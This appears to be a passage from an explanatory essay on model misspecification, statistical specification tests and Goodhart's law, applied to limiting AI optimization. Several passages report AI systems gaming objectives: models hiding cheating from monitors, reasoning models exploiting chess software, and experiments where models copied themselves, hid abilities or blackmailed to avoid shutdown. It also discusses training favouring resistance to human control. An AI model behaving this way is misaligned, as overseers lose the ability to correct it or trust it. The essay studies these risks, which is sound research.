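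Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader does not remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly behaves as the developers intend during training, so there is nothing to penalize. If it misbehaves and the developers train against the misbehavior, the model may only learn more about what this grader rewards.

Hu and colleagues propose a method, GRAFT, that uses the monitor differently. When the monitor detects cheating, GRAFT confines the resulting changes to the model to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. The cheating still earns its reward, so training does not favor hiding it. In their experiments, deleting these parameters could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, although they tested only small models and simple monitors.

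## Whether data can reveal a wrong model or a wrong target

In many of the cases so far, someone could see the error by comparing with a known standard. We knew the true curve behind the fitted line, and Gao and colleagues chose their own gold model. A developer usually has only the training sample. A statistical test on that sample can sometimes detect class misspecification, but target misspecification may leave no evidence there.

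### Testing the straight line

In 1969 the economist James Ramsey proposed the regression specification error test (RESET), which checks whether a regression has missed a curve. For the line fitted to x² with noise of standard deviation 0.3, the test has three steps:

1. Fit the line and record its prediction ŷ for every point.
2. Fit a second regression with ŷ² as an extra input.
3. Check whether the coefficient of ŷ² is further from zero than noise would explain.

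Here ŷ² is the square of a + bx, so adding it is equivalent to adding x², and the test is whether a quadratic fits significantly better than a line. RESET is more useful with many inputs, because it replaces all their squares and products, of which twenty inputs have 210, with one extra term.

To find the strength of the test, rescale the curved part that the line misses so that its mean square is one. Its true coefficient is then the square root of the approximation error, √(1/180) or 0.075, and least squares estimates it with a standard error of about 0.3/√n. The square of their ratio is

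n × (approximation error)/(noise variance) = n/16.2

This equals 1 near n = 16, where leaving out the curve starts to reduce accuracy. But a test at the 5% level rejects the line only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of rejection (80% power), the true coefficient must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The square of 2.8 is about 7.85, so the analyst needs 7.85 × 16.2, or about 127 points.

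| n | Chance that the test detects the curve | Line's excess risk ÷ quadratic's |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 42% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 70% | 2.7 |
| 127 | 80% | 3.3 |
| 200 | 94% | 4.8 |

(These are large-sample approximations, and the first row is slightly generous to the test.)

With between 16 and 127 points, the misfit is harmful, but the test often fails to detect it. For any single missing term, not just x², reaching 80% power takes nearly eight times as many examples as it takes for the term to be worth including.

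An analyst can narrow the gap by tolerating more false alarms. The threshold of √2 standard errors implicit in Mallows' Cp gives 80% power at about 82 points. Testing for more kinds of curve widens the gap. The RESET function in statsmodels, a Python library, adds both ŷ² and ŷ³ by default. The cube doesn't help here, and including it raises the number of points needed from 127 to about 156.

With very large samples, the test can instead detect errors too small to matter. With a million points, for example, it would have 80% power against an approximation error of 0.0000007.

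### Comparing two estimates, or two matrices

A Hausman test compares two estimates of the same quantity. One is the most precise available if the model is right, but a particular fault would bias it. The other is noisier but unaffected by that fault. If the estimates differ by more than noise would explain, the analyst rejects the model.

She therefore needs the standard error of the difference. Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, used the fact that, under a correct model, the most precise estimate is uncorrelated with the difference. If they were correlated, adding a small multiple of the difference to that estimate would make it even more precise, which is impossible. So the variance of the difference is the noisier estimate's variance minus the more precise estimate's variance. With standard errors of 0.5 and 0.3, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5² −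 0.3²) = 0.4.

The test's power can be low even when the fault is serious. In one simulation in *Increasing the Power of Specification Tests* (Woutersen and Hausman, 2018), the true effect of a yes-or-no input is 1, but least squares converges to 1.8 because other influences on the outcome are correlated with the input. The Hausman test compares the least squares estimate with a noisier one that uses an instrument, a variable that shifts the input and, by assumption, has no other systematic connection with the outcome. With 800 cases, the usual test at the 5% level detected the fault only 32% of the time. The fault also inflates the test's estimate of the noise, and a version of the test that removes this excess detected the fault 59% of the time.

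White's information matrix test compares H and C, the curvature and gradient matrices in the sandwich variance, which are equal if the model is correct. It can find faults that RESET is not designed to find. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment with "easy" points, the model had the right average outcome for every input, and only its noise assumption was wrong. As a result, the diagonal entry of C for each regression coefficient is twice that of H.

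The opposite holds for the line fitted to x². The misfit is small compared with the noise, so the two entries for the slope differ by only about 3%. A test based on those entries would need roughly 12,000 points for 80% power, while RESET would need 127.

The full version of White's test compares every distinct entry of the two matrices, so a model with six parameters requires 21 comparisons. *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* (Golden, Henley and colleagues, 2016) reports that instability, possibly due to the number of comparisons, long kept the test from wide use outside linear regression. In the paper's simulations of logistic regression, versions with fewer comparisons performed better.

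### Freedman's argument against general-purpose diagnostics

All of these tests look for particular kinds of fault, and David Freedman argued that this is unavoidable. His paper *Diagnostics cannot have much power against general alternatives* (2009) shows that model diagnostics have little power unless the alternatives can be defined narrowly. In his main example, no test of whether observations are independent can have more power against dependence in general than its false-alarm rate.

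If the observations may have different distributions, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for all independent observations cannot reject independence for any set of readings. Suppose an instrument gives 20 readings that climb steadily from 1 to 20, and a test rejects independence for these readings and for any very close to them. Twenty independent readings could show the same pattern if the first always fell very close to 1, the second very close to 2, and so on. The test would then reject independence nearly every time, although the readings are independent, so its false-alarm rate would be far above 5%. The same reasoning applies to any other set of readings.

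This example looks contrived, and an analyst could exclude it by assuming that all the readings have the same distribution. But the data still wouldn't reveal some kinds of dependence. Suppose the instrument has a random calibration error with a standard deviation of 0.5, shared by all 100 readings in a batch, and each reading also has its own noise with a standard deviation of 1. Within the batch, the readings look exactly like independent draws around a slightly different mean. The analyst would report a standard error of 0.1 for the average, but the correct figure is 0.51. To detect the calibration error, she needs a second instrument or an object of known size. Freedman similarly concludes that specification error in forecasting will be hard to resolve without "external calibration".

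Shah and Peters proved a parallel result in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). Suppose a hospital tests whether patients' blood pressure is related to their future costs after accounting for their risk scores. If scores are continuous, no two patients have exactly the same score, so the test has to compare patients with similar scores. The remaining small differences in score could, in principle, account for any association. Without further assumptions, a test that is valid for every continuous distribution has no more power than its false-alarm rate.

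*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) examines a weaker requirement: for each distribution, the false-alarm rate only has to be right once there is enough data. Every such test still has almost no power against some dependent distributions. But the paper constructs a test that, with enough data, detects any dependence above a chosen size.

"Omnibus" tests detect any fixed misfit in a regression, given enough data. This does not contradict Freedman, because there is no upper limit on how much data they might need. *On the lack of power of omnibus specification tests* (2009) shows that these tests have substantial power against small misfits of only a limited set of shapes, and the researcher usually doesn't know which shapes those are.

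### Why approximation error is hard to measure

A test gives only a yes-or-no result, so a developer might prefer to estimate the approximation error itself. The population risk of the best predictor in the class is often manageable to estimate, at least for a simple class, but it is difficult to estimate the lowest risk that any predictor could reach.

Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of patient, and a sample of 100 patients has outcomes coded 0 or 1. In the first case, all patients of the same kind have the same outcome, with no pattern across kinds. In the second, every patient's outcome is a coin flip. There is a 99.5% chance that no two sampled patients are of the same kind, and the data then look like 100 coin flips in both cases. But the lowest possible squared error is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A model that always predicts 1/2 has a population risk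 of 0.25 in both, so its approximation error is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second.

A sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 pairs of the same kind, enough to tell these two cases apart. With ten billion kinds of patient, a sample of that size would again be too small. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues prove the general result in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (2003). For any method of estimating the lowest squared error, and any rate at which its error might shrink as the sample grows, there is a distribution for which the expected error is at least as large as that rate would give at infinitely many sample sizes.

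An analyst can estimate the noise variance by assuming that similar inputs have similar average outcomes. Half the squared difference between the outcomes of two cases with nearly the same input is then an estimate of that variance. For bounded outcomes and an average that changes at a limited rate, Devroye and his co-authors prove that the error of such an estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n with three or four inputs, where n is the number of cases. With five or more inputs, their guarantee weakens to n to the power −2/d, where d is the number of inputs. Halving the guaranteed error then takes 32 times as much data with ten inputs, and about 1,000 times as much with twenty.

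Even with one input, this approach needs a lot of data. To check the line fitted to x², an analyst could sort the points by x, estimate the noise variance from successive pairs, and subtract it from the line's mean squared residual. She would need around 1,750 points for 80% power at the 5% level. RESET needs only 127 because it tests for a particular shape of misfit.

In classification, the corresponding quantity is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) calls predicting this rate "notoriously hard", but presents a way to check estimators without knowing its true value. Replacing some labels with random ones raises the lowest error rate by a predictable amount. With two classes, for example, randomizing 20% of the labels raises it from 10% to 18%. An estimator that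 doesn't follow such changes is unreliable. The method works well only if a classifier close to the best possible is already available.

### Tests for plausible faults

In *Limits of Econometrics*, Freedman writes that researchers should probably use diagnostics more often, although these work only when the breakdown is fairly localized. An analyst who suspects that a relationship is curved loses little by using RESET, even though it misses other faults. Woutersen and Hausman also treat the choice of which faults to test for as a trade-off, because a dataset contains limited information and a test that covers more faults generally has less power against each.

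Recent work has made the price of covering more faults clearer. Sang, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Spectral Regularization for Regression Specification Testing*, measure misspecification by approximation error and ask how small a misfit a test can find when the analyst knows only roughly how smooth the misfit is. The table gives the amount of extra data needed to detect a misfit with a tenth of the approximation error, according to their rates:

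| What the analyst knows about the misfit | Extra data needed |
|---|---|
| Its exact shape | 10 times |
| It is fairly smooth | 13 times |
| It may be much rougher | 100 times |

Sang and colleagues prove that no test can improve on the last two rates in the worst case.

Their test multiplies the residuals of pairs of cases with similar inputs. If the model is right, these products average about zero, and if it is wrong, neighbouring residuals tend to have the same sign. An older test of this type gives little weight to misfits that oscillate quickly. In the kernels Sang and colleagues use in their examples, a wave that oscillates ten times as fast gets a hundredth of the weight. For the fairly smooth misfits in the table, the older test would need at least 32 times as much data instead of 13 times as much. The new test evens out the weights by using extra inputs whose outcomes nobody has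 recorded. Being able to use such inputs is helpful in medicine, where confirming an outcome often means reading a patient's chart by hand.

Other methods handle particular complications. *Specification tests for regression models with measurement errors* (2025) covers inputs measured with noise, which can make a straight relationship look curved. *Model Checking for Regressions Based on Weighted Residual Processes* (2026) covers regressions whose number of inputs grows with the sample size. Under suitable assumptions, it is also possible to test conditional independence, meaning whether two quantities are independent given a third. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) traces the main difficulty to estimating how each of the two depends on the third, and notes that anyone who already knew this could easily build a valid test with real power.

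Small errors in a model remain hard to detect. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) simulated logistic regressions that omit a squared term. When the omission was large, the power of most tests quickly approached 100% as the sample grew, but power was considerably lower when the omission was small. *Adaptive Two-Sample Testing for Regression Discrepancy and Model Misspecification in High Dimensions* (2026) also reports limited power in some settings with many inputs and weak signals.

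Passing a test doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. Sueishi (2023) argues that correct specification and valid estimation are different issues. The paper shows that a correct specification is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased estimate, for small faults in a common class of economic models.

### Two worlds with the same data

If a linear model is fit to a curved relationship between inputs and labels, data can reveal the error. The curve is a property of P, the distribution that produces the inputs and labels, and with enough data and some smoothness an analyst can estimate P as accurately as she likes. But P does not determine whether the labels express the goal, so samples from P alone cannot reveal a wrong target.

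Two possible worlds differ in how much losing a wanted email annoys a user of the spam filter. In the first, the loss causes one unit of annoyance, the same as deleting a spam message by hand. In the second, it causes five units. Staff label emails the same way in both worlds, so the sample has exactly the same distribution. The best filter blocks both blatant and doubtful emails in the first world, where the goal is to minimize the error rate, but only the blatant ones in the second.

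Suppose a test for wrong targets uses only the labelled emails. If it raises a false alarm 5% of the time in the first world, it also raises the alarm 5% of the time in the second, where the target is wrong, so its power equals its false-alarm rate. Freedman's result about independence has the same form, but an analyst could get around that result by assuming something about P. No assumption about P helps to detect a wrong target, because P is identical in the two worlds.

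The same reasoning limits every learning method. Suppose a method ends up blocking doubtful emails with probability q. Since it receives the same data in both worlds, q is the same in both. On the earlier figures, its expected shortfall is

0.08(1 − q) in the first world and 0.16q in the second

If q is one-third, the shortfall is 0.053 in both worlds, and any other value makes it larger in one of them. So no method can guarantee a shortfall below 0.053 in both worlds, even with unlimited labelled emails.

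The argument holds only if nothing in the sample depends on the goal. If the data included users' complaints about lost emails, the complaints would probably differ between the two worlds. The provider would still have to know how complaints relate to harm, since people can't complain about an email they never knew existed.

Economists face a related problem when they infer causes from data. Freedman quotes James Heckman's view that "many models may explain the same data" and that identifying a causal model requires assumptions. Two causal models that agree on everything observed can still predict different results from an intervention, in which case an experiment can distinguish them.

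### Evidence from outside the sample

To tell the two worlds apart, the provider needs an observation whose distribution differs between them. Several kinds could work:

- Direct measurements of the goal on a few cases. The hospital study used health records in this way.
- Behaviour in a situation where the candidate goals predict different choices, as when Alice finally did the work on day nine.
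- A trial in which some users get one filter and some the other, with an outcome that users care about.
- Knowledge of how the labels arose, such as the instructions to the staff or the error rates of a diagnosis.

A small amount of the right evidence can be enough. Suppose the provider picks doubtful emails at random and asks users how much annoyance blocking each would cause, compared with delivering it. In the second world, blocking a doubtful email does an average net harm of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 units, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Roughly 93 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting this harm at the 5% level. Sang and colleagues manage without the unrecorded outcomes, but here those outcomes are the part that is hard to obtain, and extra unlabelled emails can't replace them.

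These answers could also be wrong, because users might exaggerate or forget how much a lost invoice annoyed them. The provider can compare the answers with a second measure, such as how often people search their spam folders, much as a Hausman test compares two estimates. If the two measures clearly favour different filters, at least one of them does not express the goal, though the comparison alone doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both measures can share an error. For example, diagnoses and medical costs both understate the illness of people who rarely see a doctor.

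## The proposal to limit how far general-purpose AI is optimized

If no amount of training data can reveal a wrong target, developers could respond by optimizing less. Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs a "principled limit" on optimization, and that without one, continued training is liable to end in irreversible loss of control. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training never fully achieves its objective. Maier and colleagues call the opposite belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, which holds that the trained model has the lowest population risk of any possible predictor. Approximation, estimation and optimization error all count against it.
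2. The objective never fully captures what the developers want. Human preferences are vague, differ between people, and may not be consistent even within one person. A reward model learned from feedback has the same three errors as any other model.
3. Strong optimization can turn such gaps into harm.
4. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the goal.
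5. Optimization therefore needs a limit. Developers could stop training early, leaving a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that optimization cannot go beyond a certain point.

A further step explains why the harm would be a loss of control. Instrumental convergence is the claim that an agent with almost any goal does better if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources. Human controls rule out some high-scoring actions, so training tends to favour resisting those controls. Developers can't reliably train this tendency away, because steps 1 and 2 apply to that training too. Eventually, the systems become better at evading control than people are at keeping it.

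### A gap that need not grow

The first step holds even though optimization error can be negative, because the three errors almost never add up to exactly zero. But the assumption it refutes is so strict that even a spam filter with an excess error rate of one in a million violates it, as does a useless filter. Both proposed limits would move a system further from meeting the assumption, because stopping early usually leaves training unfinished and restricting capacity adds approximation error. So violating the assumption cannot be what makes a system dangerous.

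The case for a limit requires the gap between the objective and the goal to matter more as optimization continues. But if the two never differ by more than ε, misspecification adds at most 2ε to the shortfall, however far optimization goes. Maier and colleagues would reply that nobody has such a bound for general-purpose AI, where the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves out. That is plausible, but it is an extra premise that doesn't follow from the gap's existence.

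The second step is harder to dispute. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models, told to win against a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the software to register a win, even though chess has exact rules.

### Light and heavy tails

The third step relies on theorems about a simple model of optimization. Each candidate has a goal score G and a proxy score M, and higher is better for both (unlike the losses in the accounting identity). The error is M − G. The developer keeps only candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold represents stronger optimization.

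The results depend on how often extreme values occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e⁻ᵗˣ for every t > 0, however small. Otherwise its tail is light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while a power law, such as one where the probability of exceeding x is 1/x², has a heavy tail.

Suppose half of the candidates are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0), and the error is independent of G. The table shows the share of good candidates among those that reach each threshold.

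| Error | M at least 2 | M at least 4 | M at least 10 | M at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, 1/x² | 80% | 64% | 55% | 50.5% |

To reach a threshold of 100, a good candidate needs an error of 99 and a bad one needs 100. Under a normal distribution, the larger error is vastly less likely. Under an exponential distribution, it is less likely by the same factor at any threshold, so raising the threshold stops improving the selection. Under the power law, it is almost as likely as the smaller error, so raising the threshold reverses the earlier improvement.

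*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the same stall and reversal occur when the goal score is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the goal score, like the error, can take extreme values, the result depends on which of the two has the heavier tail. Suppose the goal score G exceeds x with probability 1/x² and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x⁴. Candidates with a proxy score above 100 then have an average goal score of about 197. If we swap the two tails, the average is 1.35, compared with 1.33 for candidates chosen at random.

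El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign version, in which the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the selected candidates but the goal still rises toward its maximum. This happens when the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, so the power-law row of the table is strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition but only weak by theirs.

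The difference in definitions matters because Maier and colleagues call the strong version a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. In the table, the share of good candidates never falls below 50%, its value before selection. This holds whenever the error is independent of the goal, because a higher goal score can only make it easier for a candidate to pass the threshold. In that case, over-optimization can undo earlier gains but cannot make the average outcome worse than choosing at random.

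Maier and colleagues also state that avoiding the strong version requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. The normal row is a counterexample, because selection keeps helping there even though the goal has no tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that if the error is independent and its tail falls off fast enough, the expected goal rises without limit for any goal with a finite mean and no upper bound.

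### When the error depends on the goal

In practice, the error is unlikely to be independent of the goal, and without independence the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal but has a heavier tail when the goal is lower. Strong selection then favours worse and worse candidates, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

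Majka and El-Mhamdi study another dependent case, where the goal cannot fall below zero and large errors mostly occur when it is close to zero. Selection drives the goal toward zero, and they report that it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. With a threshold of 100, the expected goal is about 1/10,000 for a tail of 1/x² and about 1/100,000,000 for a tail of 1/x⁴. But these are also roughly the shares of candidates that pass the threshold. For a fixed, very small share, the expected goal is about the same for both tails, so the dependence causes the decline here and the exact weight of the tail hardly matters.

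Harm doesn't even require a tail. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Base probability | Acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks good because its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. Dropping the response with the lowest proxy score raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.88. Keeping only the response with the highest score instead lowers the average to 0.40.

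El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar failure in a recommendation algorithm. Users' tastes drifted toward whatever the algorithm showed them, but the measure used to choose the algorithm underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 candidates, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate.

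These examples support the warning about over-optimization but weaken the case that tails are the main cause. Defining the tail is also a problem because, as Maier and colleagues note, a developer can replace the objective with any increasing function of it. They suggest e to the power of minus the loss, which lies between 0 and 1 if the loss is never negative. This replacement keeps the ranking of candidates, so the same ones are selected, but it can completely change the tail of M − G. With a proxy limited to that range, M − G can be very large only if the goal score is very low. How badly a candidate can do then matters most, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that this is often the case in practice.

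### What developers can measure

Nobody appears to have measured the relevant tails for a trained AI system. The closest evidence comes from Kwa and colleagues, who examined the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chatbot, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found only extremely improbable ones. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13 from the chatbot.

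Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. A sample of 16,000 would also miss a one-in-a-million failure 98% of the time. These tails describe different responses from one model, whereas Maier and colleagues' argument concerns the distribution of models that training might produce. Measuring that distribution would require training many versions of the same system and measuring how well each achieves the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say it is unclear which distribution over a model's parameters would be appropriate.

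Reward models also over-optimize despite their apparently light tails, as the gold-model experiments showed. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal. They give an example of light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of the goal but occurs only when the goal is between −1 and 1. Strong selection then picks candidates from this range, although much better ones exist. (They give the limit of the expected goal as 0, but it is 1, because selection still favours the best candidates within the range.)

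Maier and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sampling error and to misspecified objectives, but the fourth step is much weaker for sampling error. A developer can't know in advance when overfitting will begin, but can watch the loss on held-out data and stop when it rises. This fails if the held-out data share a flaw with the training data. In one of Maier and colleagues' examples, an image classifier learns to associate insects with foliage, and test images with the same backgrounds would not reveal the mistake. If the target is wrong, held-out data labeled the same way don't help, so the fourth step is convincing in that case unless the developer has other evidence about the goal.

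### From agency to loss of control

Maier and colleagues make the last part of their argument conditional on instrumental convergence, which they acknowledge some philosophers dispute. Even if instrumental convergence is correct, a falling goal score does not necessarily mean loss of control. For example, a chatbot that learns to flatter its users may serve them worse and worse and still be easy to switch off.

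The first step is also hard to reconcile with this one. Instrumental convergence is easiest to defend for a system that pursues some goal very effectively, but if training never fully achieves its objective, it may produce a collection of habits instead of such a system. Maier and colleagues can answer that optimization needn't be perfect, because resisting control will tend to become more common if it raises the score even slightly and training explores such behaviour. They also cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hid their abilities or resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but the argument depends on further optimization generally making it more common, which they don't show.

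The strength of the argument depends largely on what training rewards. The argument is strong if a system often scores higher by getting around its supervisors. If accepting correction doesn't lower its score, training puts much less pressure on it to resist, although it might still learn to resist for other reasons.

### Where to set the limit

The proposal includes no number, unit or procedure for choosing a limit. Unless someone can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a given limit leaves a safety margin. Stopping earlier might not be safer either. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations for one heavy-tailed error, the goal rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before, though they warn that the result may not be reliable.

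As a rough rule, they also suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. This is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the three-response example, the rule gives 54%, close to the best choice, which was to drop the worst-scoring response and keep the remaining 51%. The match is partly luck, since the rule comes from models with independent errors. Using the rule also requires an estimate of the correlation, so someone has to measure the goal on at least some candidates.

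In the 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives a similar warning without using tails or probabilities. Neth does not discuss Maier and colleagues, but examines when it is harmful to maximize a proxy that ignores some valuable things. Suppose people value two things, in amounts x and y, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x alone pushes y to zero and x to about 4.25. The harm depends on how much y there was to lose. If both amounts started at 3, the total value, x + y, falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises slightly from 4.

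Neth proposes stopping when things get worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires less information than setting a limit in advance, but someone still has to notice the decline. The effects of optimization may be delayed, a decline may have other causes, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth's results concern only the long run, so they also do not show when further optimization starts to make things worse.

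Any limit on optimization also needs a unit to measure it in. The usual choice for language models is KL divergence from the base policy, but Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit can fail completely when the proxy's error has a heavy tail. Suppose the base policy's proxy scores exceed x with probability 1/x². The table shows two ways to raise the average score by 10 by making very high-scoring responses more common. The last column uses the Rényi divergence of order 2, log Σ π(y)²/π₀(y), where π is the new policy and π₀ is the base policy.

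| New policy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 responses scores above 10,000 | 0.005 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 200,000 responses scores above 1,000,000 | 0.00007 | 3.3 |

A policy can thus gain a large proxy score with almost no increase in KL divergence, and if the extreme scores are errors, performance on the actual goal barely changes. Rényi divergence penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far proxy scores can rise for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In the paper's experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL penalties did.

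The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests the simpler limit of capping how much more likely any action can become than it was under the base policy. In the three-response example, suppose no response may become more than ten times as likely. The probability of Response 3 can then be at most 20%, and the policy with the highest proxy score has an average acceptability of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the base policy. More generally, the average harm from responses can be at most ten times the base policy's average, regardless of the tails or the dependence. But the cap is only useful if the base policy is already fairly safe, and it also prevents the system from becoming much better at anything the base policy rarely did well.

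### The burden of proof

Maier and colleagues' best reply to many of these objections is that loss of control would be irreversible. Developers usually fix a proxy after seeing it fail. That approach is inadequate if one failure could be permanent and a capable system might undermine oversight before anyone noticed. Maier and colleagues therefore don't need to prove that harmful over-optimization is likely. If further optimization brings a benefit of 1 when it goes well and a loss of 1,000 when it goes badly, it is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.1%. No existing theorem or measurement can establish that the chance is that low for a frontier system.

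The missing measurements matter less on this view. If nobody knows the tails or how the error depends on the goal, that is a reason to ask the developer, who wants to continue, for the evidence. The counterexamples above show that over-optimization can be harmless under certain conditions, but a developer would still have to show that they hold.

The argument for a limit applies at every level of optimization, including levels developers passed long ago, so it can't show where to stop without some estimate of how the risk changes with further training. A limit could also mean giving up the benefits of better systems, and restricting capacity could make a model worse at understanding what people want. In an online summary, Maier and colleagues describe the paper as a case for being "very cautious about pushing optimization too far". Their argument supports that advice better than it supports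 a fixed limit, because caution can mean specific requirements, such as measuring the goal directly before each large increase in training and testing whether the system still accepts correction.
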